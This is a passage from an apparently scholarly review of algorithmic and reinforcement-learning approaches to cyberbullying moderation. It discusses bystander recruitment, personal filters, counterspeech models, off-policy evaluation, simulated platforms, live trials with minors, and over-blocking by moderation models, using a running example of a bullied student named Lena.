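The independent cascade also gives each active user only one chance to influence a neighbour, which is an odd way to model weeks of pressure in a school class. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users instead produce more of whatever kind of message their neighbours post. In the main case they study, bullying dies out if the share of harmless messages is above a threshold and takes over if it is below. One recruit might then achieve nothing where three could change the whole group, so an agent trained on the cascade would spread its recruits out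 when it should concentrate them.

Some of the measures in that paper would also be hard to defend. Besides delaying messages, they include altering the number of likes or followers that users see, and users who discovered they had been deceived about their popularity would trust the platform less. In simulations, the method eliminated bullying even when more than 60% of messages were bullying at the start, but these simulations assume that users influence each other in the way the method relies on.

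### The network, the recruits and the target

Even if bullying is contagious, a platform does not know how likely it is to spread from one user to another. ToupleGDD's main setting gives every account that can influence a user an equal share of the influence. With 50 such accounts, each has a 2% chance of influencing the user, whether it belongs to their best friend or a football club. The tests on real data therefore use real connections but assumed probabilities. For Lena, the most important connections may be between people who sit together at lunch and hardly interact online.

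Recruits may also refuse. If $x$ agrees to help with probability $q$, asking $x$ prevents an expected $1.2q$ cases. If $y$ is certain to agree, asking $y$ prevents 0.3, so $x$ is the better choice only if $q$ is above 0.25. A close friend of Jonas may well be less likely than that to agree, and might also tell him about the request. Chen and colleagues mention earlier research in which a chosen person may decline. Sequential decisions could be more useful here, since the platform could ask $x$, wait for the answer, and then decide whether to ask $y$.

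Willing people can fail to help because they don't notice the problem. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, had 34 young adults practise speaking up against cyberbullying on a simulated social network whose other users were language models. The participants' attention shifted before they intervened, and once it had, they found tactful things to say on their own. The study is small, and nobody in the simulation could take revenge on them later. Still, it suggests that a platform should draw bystanders' attention to the bullying before it tries to teach them what to write.

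The most serious omission is the target. The recruiting problem counts only the people who join the bullying, so it treats the first bully's behaviour as given. Suppose Jonas sends Lena ten hostile messages a week, and he draws in an average of 1.2 people who each send her two. She then gets an average of 12.4 a week. If recruiting $x$ stops anyone from joining Jonas, the problem is fully solved by the model's measure, but Lena still gets ten hostile messages a week.

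Rao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online conflict resolution*, address this directly. Their algorithm looks for people who will encourage the attackers' close friends to act as mediators. If $m$ friends try to persuade an attacker, and each succeeds with probability $\beta$, the attacker stops with probability

$$1 - (1-\beta)^m$$

If two friends talk to each of the twelve classmates involved, and each friend independently has a 20% chance of persuading a classmate to stop, the probability that a given classmate stops is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. On average, about four of the twelve would stop.

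The algorithm minimises the sum, over everyone under attack, of the share of their attackers who continue. In one of the paper's examples, counting mediators would lead to the wrong choice, because the recruit who wins over three mediators frees nobody completely, while another who wins over only one frees two people.

However, scoring by the share of each target's attackers who are persuaded works against people with many attackers. Persuading a user's only attacker improves the total by 1, but persuading one of Lena's twelve improves it by only 1/12. With few recruits, the algorithm will tend to address quarrels between two people rather than pile-ons. Counting hostile messages would be better. The method takes the chance of persuading each attacker as a known input and uses a greedy algorithm with reverse sampling, so a platform can count the target's suffering without reinforcement learning.

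### Filters that learn from one user

A personal filter protects the target without involving her friends. It hides messages she prefers not to see, but everyone else can still see them. Rahaman and Sen (2026) propose such filters in *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication*, a revised version of a 2019 workshop paper. They call each filter an agent, but it learns by supervised classification, without rewards or exploration.

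About 360 paid crowdworkers each read 75 tweets, rated how harassing each one was, and said whether they would want it filtered. Five people judged each tweet. All five agreed on only 18% of the tweets, and they split three to two on about 45%. Some participants wanted to filter nothing, and others wanted to filter everything.

The researchers trained a separate filter for each participant and compared it with a general filter trained on the majority's decisions. The personal filters predicted people's choices better in almost all cases. This is strong evidence that one threshold can't suit everyone, but it doesn't show that the filters learned much about the messages. If someone wants to hide nearly everything, a filter that hides nearly everything will also do better than a general one.

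Rahaman and Sen tested this with a simple rule that always follows a person's more frequent choice. If someone wanted to hide 50 of the 75 tweets, the rule hides all 75. The table compares three types of learned filter with this rule.

| Type of personal filter | Users for whom it beat the rule | Users for whom it did worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 136 | 52 | 169 |
| Random forest | 143 | 132 | 83 |
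| Support vector machine | 166 | 149 | 42 |

Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from individual words, was the safest choice, but it did no better than the rule for 62% of users. Each filter learned from only about 60 labelled tweets, and more feedback might help the people in the middle, whose preferences were hardest to predict.

The participants were also judging tweets from strangers. Lena would want to hide "Saved you a seat!" if Jonas sent it but might welcome it from a friend, so her filter would also need the sender's history.

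A filter that kept learning by reinforcement would also get no feedback from Lena on the messages it hid, so it couldn't learn which ones she would have wanted to see. To find out, it would have to show her some messages that it predicts will hurt her. A folder of hidden messages that she or someone she trusts can check would avoid this and preserve evidence of threats. Without the folder, she might miss a threat that everyone else at school has read.

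### Agents as bystanders

Other researchers want an agent to act as the bystander. In *Multi-Agent Systems for Bullying Intervention*, Zhinin-Vera, González-García and colleagues (2025) outline an observer agent for schools. It watches a bully and a victim and can keep observing, intervene, or involve a teacher. It receives a positive reward when an intervention succeeds.

The agent would first infer what the people involved feel and intend; it might, for example, interpret a defensive posture as fear. It would then discard actions that break social norms or do not fit its role, so an agent acting as a mediator would favour dialogue over punishment. Finally, it would predict how the bully and victim might react to each remaining action, and give a bonus to actions that reflect values such as empathy and safety.

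This agent would explore by reasoning about other people's mental states, whereas an ordinary agent would try actions at random. That is an advantage in bullying cases, because random experiments on a frightened child would be hard to justify. But the paper presents a design without an experiment and leaves open what counts as a successful intervention. A victim's silence, for example, could mean that she feels safe or that she has given up. The agent would also depend on gestures and facial expressions, which are rarely available on social networks.

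### Writing replies to abuse

An agent can also respond with counterspeech, replies that oppose abuse. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write counterspeech. The model first learns from existing examples, then writes its own replies. A classifier predicts how the conversation would continue after each reply, and the reward is higher if it predicts a more civil conversation or that the author of the hateful comment will return without being hateful. The training also limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, as GRPO normally does.

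During training, no real person reacts to the replies, so the result depends on how well the classifier predicts people's reactions. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) studies this prediction as a separate task, in which a model predicts whether someone who posted a hateful comment will return after counterspeech and whether their new comment will be hateful. Systematic errors in such predictions would distort the reward.

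The second type of reward is also a poor fit for bullying. In a political debate, bringing a hateful stranger back for a constructive discussion may be a good result, but Lena would probably prefer Jonas to stay away from her posts, and even a polite comment from him could continue the joke. Repeat contact would be a better basis for the reward here too.

Context can improve the replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) adapts language models to Reddit's style and gives some of them up to two earlier messages from the same conversation. Two messages would be too few for Jonas's comments.

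### What happens when people reply

Field experiments on people's real accounts have had mixed results. In an experiment described in *Behind the Counter* (2024), bots with different apparent races and social status replied to users of racist slurs. Replies from a bot that appeared to be a high-status white man significantly reduced the users' later slurs. So the same words can have different effects depending on who seems to be speaking, and a reward based on text alone would not account for this.

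According to *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), studies generally find that counterspeech reduces later hate speech, though some researchers have found machine-written replies less persuasive than human ones. The review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), however, calls the effects debated and notes that researchers measure them in very different ways.

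Arguing can also make things worse. Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020), in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, used automated Twitter accounts to expose people with anti-immigration views to opposing opinions. Users consistently used more extreme anti-immigration language than a control group when a bot both contacted them and argued for immigration. Political opinions differ from bullying, but a teenager publicly corrected by several classmates could react the same way.

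Organised replies may work better than scattered ones. Garland, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, analysed 180,000 political conversations on German Twitter and found signs that counterspeech helps curb hateful rhetoric, especially when people organise it. They make no causal claim, but if the pattern is causal, that is a reason to recruit a small group rather than ask one person to stand up to a bully alone.

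Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, automatically posted 753 machine-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement with tweets that had at least ten views fell by more than 20%. This could limit the audience for abuse, but it doesn't show that the people posting it became less hostile or that the refugees felt better. The test also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which would need a separate comparison with an ordinary language model.

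### Who does the work

The recruiting algorithms limit the number of supporters but otherwise attach no penalty to recruiting one. The most valuable recruit in the example is also the one closest to the bully. If $x$ speaks up, Jonas will know whom to blame, and the two may see each other at school the next morning. The reward should therefore include a penalty for each recruit that rises with the risk of retaliation. A limit on how often the platform may ask the same person would also help, because otherwise an agent will keep returning to the few people who always say yes.

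Recruiting bystanders can also harm the suspected bully. In the earlier example of a recogniser with 31% precision, 69 of every 100 flags were wrong. If each flag prompted five classmates to confront someone, the platform would be organising a small pile-on against an innocent person in each of those 69 cases. These people would keep their accounts, but they could hardly appeal against their classmates' anger.

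Asking recruits to contact the target privately is much safer. She gets company without her friends having to confront anyone, and if the flag is wrong, she has only received a few kind messages. The platform should ask her first, because asking others for help reveals her situation to them, and she might not want her friends to know that the system flagged her as a victim.

Private support leaves the canteen clips online, though, and a personal filter hides them only from Lena. These measures make sense while a case is uncertain, or alongside a penalty too mild to stop the bullying alone. Once a moderator has confirmed that Jonas is bullying Lena, relying on her and her friends to cope would spare him a restriction and leave the burden on them.

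## Testing in simulation and in live trials

A platform can test an agent in five stages before letting it decide whether to warn Jonas, restrict him or ask Lena's friends to support her. The first three stages affect no real users. Before each stage, the platform should decide what result would stop the process, because people easily explain away a bad result once they have spent months on a system.

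| Stage | What the platform does | What would stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Past logs | Estimates how the agent would have handled old cases | No improvement on the existing rules, or too few old cases with the actions the agent prefers |
| Simulation | Lets the agent act on artificial users | An advantage that vanishes under other plausible assumptions, or harm that returns when penalties end |
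| Silent running | Records the agent's choices on live cases while the existing system decides | Reviewers who mostly reject the agent's choice where the two differ, or much higher error rates for one group of users |
| Limited trial | Lets the agent decide in a few randomly chosen communities | More hostile contact for targets than under the existing rules, or a credible threat left unanswered |
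| Wider release | Adds communities step by step | Results clearly worse than in the trial |

### Estimating an untried policy from past decisions

Old records show the results of the actions a platform took, but not what other actions would have achieved. Inverse propensity scoring can estimate those results if the old policy chose partly at random and the platform recorded the probability (propensity) of each choice. *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

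Let $\pi_0$ be the old policy, $\pi$ the new one, and $y_i$ the number of further abusive messages in case $i$. The estimated number of messages per case under the new policy is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\, y_i$$

The fraction gives more weight to actions that the old policy rarely took, because each of those cases has to represent many similar ones that got a different action.

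Suppose the old policy handled ten cases, with a 0.8 chance of a warning and a 0.2 chance of a restriction in each. Eight users got a warning and sent 40 further abusive messages in total, while two got a restriction and sent 4 in total. For a policy that always warns, each warned case has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each restricted case has a weight of 0, so the estimate is 1.25 × 40 / 10 = 5.0 messages per case. For a policy that always restricts, each restricted case has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each warned case has a weight of 0, so the estimate is 5 × 4 / 10 = 2.0.

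Simple averages would give the same answers here, because the probabilities were the same in every case. The weights matter when the old policy was stricter in serious cases, as most policies are. Here is another invented example:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a restriction | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Further messages after a warning | 2 | 10 |
| Further messages after a restriction | 1 | 6 |

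The warned cases, most of them mild, average 3.6 further messages. The restricted cases, most of them severe, average 5.0. Restrictions therefore look worse than warnings, although they work better for both mild and severe cases. Inverse propensity scoring estimates an average of 6.0 further messages if every case is warned and 3.5 if every case is restricted, which is correct for this mix of cases.

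The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a small sample. If the old policy in the first example had happened to restrict three users instead of two, and each had again sent two messages, the estimate for always restricting would have risen from 2.0 to 3.0. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, and would give 2.0 here.

The old policy's probabilities also affect how much a platform can learn from its logs. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a recommendation system with 10,000 possible actions. A thousand records from a policy that concentrated on the ten most promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose among all 10,000 at random. A moderator with only four or five actions would gain much less from such concentration, but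 a platform should still mostly take the actions it believes are best and give the other acceptable ones a small, known probability.

Human moderators may overrule the system for reasons they don't write down, which makes the recorded probability wrong. The method also assumes that the outcome of a case depends only on the action taken in that case. Douglas and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail on social platforms, where users affect each other.

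A platform can estimate the effect of a single decision from its logs, but it can hardly evaluate an eight-week plan this way. If the old policy restricted users with probability 0.2 each week, only about one case in 390,000 would have eight restrictions in a row by chance.

### Actions that the logs don't contain

Inverse propensity scoring fails completely for an action that the old policy never took. If the new policy would suspend everyone in the ten cases above, every weight is zero, because none of the logged actions is a suspension. The estimate is then zero abusive messages per case, which makes suspension appear to end all abuse even though it was never tested.

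Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that more data doesn't solve the problem of actions missing from the logs. The error equals the expected reward from those actions, and an algorithm that searches the logs for the best policy can pick a bad one even with infinitely many records. The risk is especially high when the reward is negative, such as minus the number of abusive messages, because the method then gives the missing actions the best possible score.

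Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for actions that are missing from the logs. A platform can forbid the new policy from taking those actions, but then it can't discover that one of them is better. It can predict the missing outcomes from similar cases, but the predictions may be wrong. Or it can consider only policies that rarely take such actions, which the researchers found particularly effective. For a moderation agent, the third remedy would mean staying fairly close to the existing rules at first.

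Most platforms use fixed rules, which makes the problem worse. If a rule always warns first-time offenders, the logs contain no evidence of how a restriction would affect them. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods can't evaluate or learn about untried actions from the logs of such a rule. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes a method that borrows records from other places, such as other countries or hospitals. A platform could do the same if its rules differ between countries and teenagers in those countries respond to a restriction in similar ways.

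A platform that follows fixed rules can estimate the effect of an intervention by comparing cases just above and below the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did on Facebook. This only works for borderline cases. To estimate the effect on other cases, the platform has to randomize some of its decisions or build a simulation.

### Simulating a whole platform

The most detailed simulation of choosing moderation responses comes from Tessa and colleagues, who published it in September 2026. They ran it ten times, each time with 10,000 users over 100 time steps. Each user has their own tendency to post, write harmful posts and attract engagement. In each run, all the moderators they compared started with the same users, who would have written the same posts without intervention.

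A moderator can choose among five actions for each post. Doing nothing has no effect. A warning makes the author's future posts 10% less harmful on average. Demotion reduces the post's contribution to harm, activity and engagement by 75%. Removal deletes the post and lowers both the harmfulness of the author's future posts and the author's activity by 20%. A ban deletes the post and permanently ends the author's activity.

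Every action also has a range of severity for which it counts as proportionate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range is 0.2 to 0.4 for a warning and 0.8 to 1 for a ban. For an action $a$ on a post of severity $v$, with a range from $v_a^{\min}$ to $v_a^{\max}$, the penalty is

$$P(a,v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v_a^{\min} \le v \le v_a^{\max} \\ (v_a^{\min} - v)^2 & \text{if } v < v_a^{\min} \\ (v - v_a^{\max})^2 & \text{if } v > v_a^{\max} \end{cases}$$

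For a post with severity 0.5, banning the user who wrote it incurs a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, while removing the post, which is proportionate from a severity of 0.6, incurs only 0.01. The penalty also applies to responses that are too mild, but it is calculated for each post separately. "Saved you a seat!" would have a severity near zero, so any action against Jonas would be penalized as excessive, even after three weeks of such comments.

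The total loss is the sum of this penalty and the squared relative deviations of harmfulness, activity and engagement from their desired levels. For example, if activity stays 20% below its desired level, the shortfall adds 0.04 to the loss.

| Moderator | Actions per run, ordinary conditions | Loss, ordinary conditions | Loss, surge of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0 | 0.621 | 1.565 |
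| Fixed removal | 40,882 | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Removal with an adjustable threshold | 37,835 | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Proportionate rules | 46,819 | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 71,566 | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| PID controller | 55,516 | 0.065 | 0.661 |

Fixed removal deletes every post with a severity above 0.7. The proportionate rules apply the action whose range contains the post's severity. The last two moderators are feedback controllers, which compare the platform's state with the desired one at every step and adjust their actions. For each post, the predictive controller chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, which includes an estimate of the action's effects over 50 steps. The PID controller uses the current deviation, the accumulated past deviations and the latest change to calculate how much correction the platform needs, then selects actions that add up to roughly that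 amount.

Fixed removal does worse than no moderation because each deletion permanently reduces the author's activity. But activity and engagement together count twice as much as harmfulness, and giving harmfulness about 15% more weight would put fixed removal ahead.

In the surge scenario, users temporarily become more likely to write harmful posts. The proportionate rules respond with many more bans, and since the banned users never return, activity stays low after the surge. The controllers rely mainly on removals. The PID controller restores activity best but allows a little more harm. It does about as well with its look-ahead switched off, so in this simulation its advantage seems to come mostly from feedback.

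The two controllers had large advantages over the other moderators. They minimised nearly the same loss that the researchers used to score them, and they were given the average effect of every action. They planned with these assumed effects and did not learn, so the results are not evidence that a reinforcement learning agent could learn the effects itself. Tessa and colleagues describe how to add learning but did not test it.

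Some of the assumed effects are also too optimistic. The 10% reduction after a warning is based on the Twitter experiment by Yildirim and colleagues. They found no effect over a month, but the simulation treats the reduction as permanent. A platform using such a simulation should let the effect fade after a week, add some retaliation, and check whether the agent still beats the existing rules.

The simulated posts also have an author and a severity but no recipient, and the simulation measures harm only as a total for the whole platform. A controller could therefore bring that total down to the desired level even if all the remaining hostility were directed at one person, such as Lena.

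### When harm returns after a penalty

A simulation can also show whether bullying resumes when a penalty ends. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, proposes a test with three phases. In the first, something harmful starts to spread through a simulated network. In the second, the source is inactive for 200 steps, long enough for ordinary penalties to fade. In the third, the same source returns under the same visible conditions. The agent's policy is frozen and its memory reset, but the platform keeps its own records. The main measure is

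$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{largest number of users reached the second time}}{\text{largest number of users reached the first time}}$$

On networks of 250 users, an agent trained with ordinary penalties for delayed harm had a ratio of 1.01, so the harm spread just as far again. An agent that could see a record of past harm but could not change how content spread had a ratio of 0.98. When the platform itself used that record to make content less likely to spread into previously harmed parts of the network, the ratio fell to 0.33, and the agent still earned 82% of the normal reward. Switching off this mechanism only for the third phase raised the ratio back to 0.91, which is good evidence that the mechanism caused the improvement.

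The ratios near 1 are not very surprising, because Hiremath proves that the expected spread must be the same both times if the policy, its memory and the platform's reactions are the same. The test can therefore help check whether anything lasting has changed, but it doesn't show that penalties never change people, because its simulated users cannot learn from a penalty and some real users do. The paper's reference list still contains a placeholder, so someone should reproduce the numbers before relying on them.

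For Lena, the source could be the canteen clip. If the platform suspended Jonas for a week and kept no other record, he could post the clip again on the eighth day. If it also stored a digital fingerprint of the clip, it could block every new copy, including those from the eleven classmates. The fingerprint would not stop Jonas from posting other things.

A lasting record about a person is riskier, because a mistaken flag would keep counting against someone who did nothing wrong. Hiremath also tested a record that fades slowly, which lets old mistakes expire. The ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.38, a small loss of protection.

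### Language models as simulated users

Tessa and colleagues represent a post by a few numbers. Other researchers have language models play the users and write their posts, replies and reactions to moderators. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) gave a language model 30 profiles with different personalities and backgrounds. They ran every simulation once without moderation and again with each type of moderation, keeping everything else the same.

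A standard message to users who had written something toxic made no consistent difference to toxicity. A message tailored to the user reduced total toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of five runs, but three of these reductions were only weakly significant. Banning users after their second violation roughly halved toxicity but also removed 45% of all posts and comments. The bans were hardly better than chance at separating toxic content from harmless content.

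About 7% of the generated posts and comments were not believable. Fidone and colleagues also did not check whether the simulated users react to moderation as people do, which is the main thing one would want to learn from the simulation. The language model receives the moderator's message as part of its instructions, so it may comply more readily than a teenager annoyed at being corrected.

The closest comparison between simulated users and real people concerns news. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news posts to the feeds of simulated users and included 13,835 of those users in the analysis. They compared the results with a field experiment in which real people saw more news on YouTube. News rose by 6.6 or 11.0 percentage points as a share of the simulated users' activity, depending on how much was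 added, and by 16.3 points as a share of the videos people watched. The field experiment also added more news than the simulation did. For each extra percentage point of news in the feed, the increase was 1.33 or 1.11 points in the simulation and 1.36 in the field experiment.

This is encouraging, but the simulation's largest effect came from moving news to the top of the feed, and there was no comparable experiment with people. Even without intervention, 70% of the simulated users' reactions went to the first three posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but a language model receives the whole feed as one long text and may favour its beginning for technical reasons. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide what to test on people, not to replace those tests.

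Toxic behaviour is harder to imitate than an interest in news. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had language models reply to political posts in place of 1,186 real X users. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. Models given only a user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. When they were also given the user's earlier posts, they usually wrote replies more toxic than most of those posts, and Google's models produced more toxic replies overall than the real users did. A simulation of Jonas could therefore make him too polite or too aggressive, depending on how much information about him the model is given.

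Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found that a classifier could still identify machine-written replies with 70% to 80% accuracy after attempts to make them more human. Toxicity was among the most informative clues. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) instead asked people to judge whole discussions and concluded that language models can write realistic ones. Both findings can hold because a classifier can detect patterns that readers miss. But realistic conversations are not enough for testing a moderator. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) points out that they don't guarantee realistic patterns across a platform, such as how many users take part in a pile-on.

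Simulated populations also tend to match people's average opinions but vary far less than real people do, according to *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025). This is a serious weakness for testing cyberbullying interventions, because a small number of unusually persistent people may do much of the bullying, and a simulation that gets the average user right could leave them out.

Small technical choices can also change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Writing the same description of a player in a different format changed the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and by one point in another. The researchers argue that claims about moderation need the strictest checks,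 because people may mistake simulated effects for predictions. A platform should at least repeat its simulation with several models and several versions of the instructions, and drop any conclusion that holds in only some of them.

Newer models may imitate people better, but a platform would have to show this for its own users. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, argue that researchers should validate simulated users in the setting they were fitted to. A review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that validation still gets too little attention in most work. A good check would be to simulate a trial with a known result, such as the Roblox comparison of one-hour and one-day suspensions, before predicting the result of a new one.

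Researchers can also combine simulated bullies with real participants, as Yang and colleagues did. In their experiment, a displayed toxicity indicator fell by about 10% when a participant persuaded another bystander to post a supportive message, and rose by about 50% when an intervention made the bully escalate. The designers chose these percentages, so they are not evidence of how real bullies behave. The approach is still suitable for testing how a platform should ask bystanders for help, because the participants' decisions were real.

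### Running silently on live cases

In the third stage, the agent receives real cases as they arrive and records what it would do, while the existing system makes the decisions. This shows whether the agent is fast enough, whether any of its information is missing, and how many people it would warn or suspend in an ordinary week.

If the agent and the existing rules agree on 95% of 10,000 weekly cases, reviewers can focus on the other 500. They should read the whole exchange without knowing which choice came from the agent. If the agent would have suspended Lena for telling her classmates to shut up, a reviewer would probably notice, and engineers could fix the problem before it affected anyone.

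But silent running can't show whether the agent's choices would have worked better. If the agent would have restricted Jonas but the existing system warned him, the platform only sees what happened after the warning. Reviewers can judge whether a restriction would have been reasonable, but only a live trial can show whether it would have protected Lena.

### When treating one account affects another

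The simplest live trial randomly assigns accounts to the agent or to the existing rules. Meta tested PRO, its system for choosing responses to scraping, this way. The comparison is fair only if the treatment of one account doesn't affect the results of others. Statisticians call such an effect interference.

In one example from the simulation by Fidone and colleagues, a user writes a milder reply after a moderator's message, and another user who received no message then answers more mildly too. Fraiberger's trial in Nigeria had a similar result among real people, with hateful posts getting fewer reposts even from users who hadn't seen the campaign's videos.

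Suppose Jonas and a friend each send Lena ten hostile messages a month. The trial assigns Jonas to a group that gets suspended and his friend to a group that doesn't. The friend gets angry and sends 14 messages instead of ten. A comparison of the two accounts suggests that the suspension prevented 14 messages, but it prevented only six, because Lena gets 14 instead of 20. If the friend instead gets scared and sends only four, the comparison suggests that the suspension prevented four messages, although Lena gets 16 fewer.

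The usual solution is to randomise whole communities, so that Jonas, his friend and Lena all get the same policy. The platform can then count the hostile messages each target receives from anyone, so the count reflects both retaliation and deterrence. The platform rarely knows who goes to school together, but it can group accounts that interact often. Some influence will still cross between groups, for instance if Jonas has a cousin at another school.

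Randomising communities makes a trial less precise, because people in the same community tend to have similar results. With $m$ accounts per community and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the number of accounts needed grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 200 accounts per community and a correlation of 0.05 between accounts in the same community, the variance of the estimated effect is about 11 times what it would be if the accounts were unrelated. A trial with 100,000 accounts in 500 communities is therefore about as informative as one with 9,100 unrelated accounts. A small platform may not have enough communities to detect a modest improvement.

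The trial also has to continue after the longest penalty ends, so that time spent locked out isn't mistaken for better behaviour, as it may have been in the Roblox trials.

### Leaving protection to chance

If a restriction leads to 2.0 further abusive messages per case and a warning leads to 5.0, an agent that still tries warnings in 5% of 10,000 cases causes about 1,500 additional abusive messages, which go to people who did not choose to take part in the trial.

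A good argument for running trials anyway is that the existing rules are often guesses too, and without a comparison, a platform could give everyone the worse response for years. When nobody knows which of two reasonable responses is better, choosing between them at random doesn't knowingly disadvantage anyone. The Roblox trial stayed close to this principle, because everyone who broke the rules got a suspension and only its length was random.

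The argument doesn't justify withholding help that the platform has good reason to believe works. A trial should not randomly assign confirmed bullying to "no action", and credible threats should go straight to a person. The agent learns less about unusual actions if it explores only acceptable responses, as in the narrow first trial suggested earlier, but that is an acceptable trade-off.

Minors make consent more difficult. Lena is fifteen and may have told nobody at home, so asking her parents for permission could reveal the bullying to them when she doesn't want them to know. Asking Jonas could change the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. General terms of service are a weak substitute for consent, since few teenagers expect them to cover an experiment on how well the platform protects them. The platform could instead have the trial reviewed by an independent committee that includes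 young people and child protection specialists. The platform should also tell users that such trials take place, and let any target ask for a human moderator at any time.

The committee should set the stopping rules in advance. Daily checks increase the risk of stopping because of a chance fluctuation, so early results normally have to be more extreme to count. The committee can reasonably accept more false alarms about harm to targets, because ending a useful trial too soon does less harm than letting a harmful one continue.

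If the trial succeeds, the platform can introduce the agent to more communities in random order until all of them have it, using those still waiting as a comparison. The platform should freeze the policy during the rollout, because an agent that retrains every day may soon behave differently from the one that passed the trial. A major update or a new action should go through the earlier stages again, because PRO at first used its new action poorly on Facebook.

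## Wrongly blocked users and posts

Suppose people on a network send one million messages a day, and 0.5% of these are bullying. A recogniser with 90% recall flags 4,500 of the 5,000 bullying messages. If it also flags 1% of the 995,000 harmless messages, it wrongly flags 9,950. Its precision is 31%, because 4,500 of the 14,450 flagged messages are bullying. Precision was about the same in the earlier example of comment threads, because bullying was twice as common there but the recogniser also flagged twice the share of harmless messages.

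A model's false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the recogniser could flag only 500 harmless messages, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.05%.

Over-blocking means removing, hiding or punishing speech and users that broke no rule. It falls mostly on people who write messages every day that look like bullying but aren't, which most people rarely do. If mistakes were random, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a month would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag at the 1% rate. The actual chance is higher for the affected group and lower for most other people.

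### Whose messages look like bullying

Moderation systems can wrongly block teasing between friends. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) gives the example of a woman who greets a close friend with a sexual insult. Between the two of them it may be affectionate, but the same greeting from several people can be harmful. Meta's rules forbid the word regardless of intent, so removing the friendly greeting would not be counted as a mistake, even though it prevents no bullying.

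Targets who answer back also risk being wrongly blocked, as Lena did when she told her classmates to shut up. Training data can make this worse. At least six of the ten datasets that Yi and Zubiaga surveyed rely on crowdworkers, who may base their labels on offensive words if they have not been trained to recognise bullying. A model trained on such labels will tend to flag anyone who swears.

People who quote abuse to condemn or report it repeat the abusive words. If one of Lena's friends writes "Stop calling her a freak", the comment contains the same insult as the messages the friend is objecting to.

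Dialect also causes mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews studies from 2019 in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". Annotators applied that label less often when researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the annotators' labels. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested classifiers that predate current language models.

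However, some older classifiers are still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. If the same harmless message scores 0.30 in standard American English and 0.54 in African American English, a platform that applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone removes only the African American English version.

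### Error rates of recent moderation models

Sabadin and colleagues also tested three guard models from 2025, which are language models trained to screen text for harm. The test sentences included harmless ones that resemble hate speech, such as criticism of a hateful remark, and hateful ones without slurs or swearing. Each table cell gives the share of harmless sentences the model flagged, followed by the share of hateful ones it missed.

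| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary messages, because the test consists of difficult cases. The models were also designed to screen requests to chatbots, not posts, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. But even if difficult cases made up only 1% of the harmless messages in the opening example, the large Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag about 2,600 of these cases a day at its English rate.

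The small model flagged about 65% of sentences that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it. The larger models were much better at separating hateful from harmless sentences in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi. This widened the gap between languages, so platforms can't assume that a more capable model will serve all their users better.

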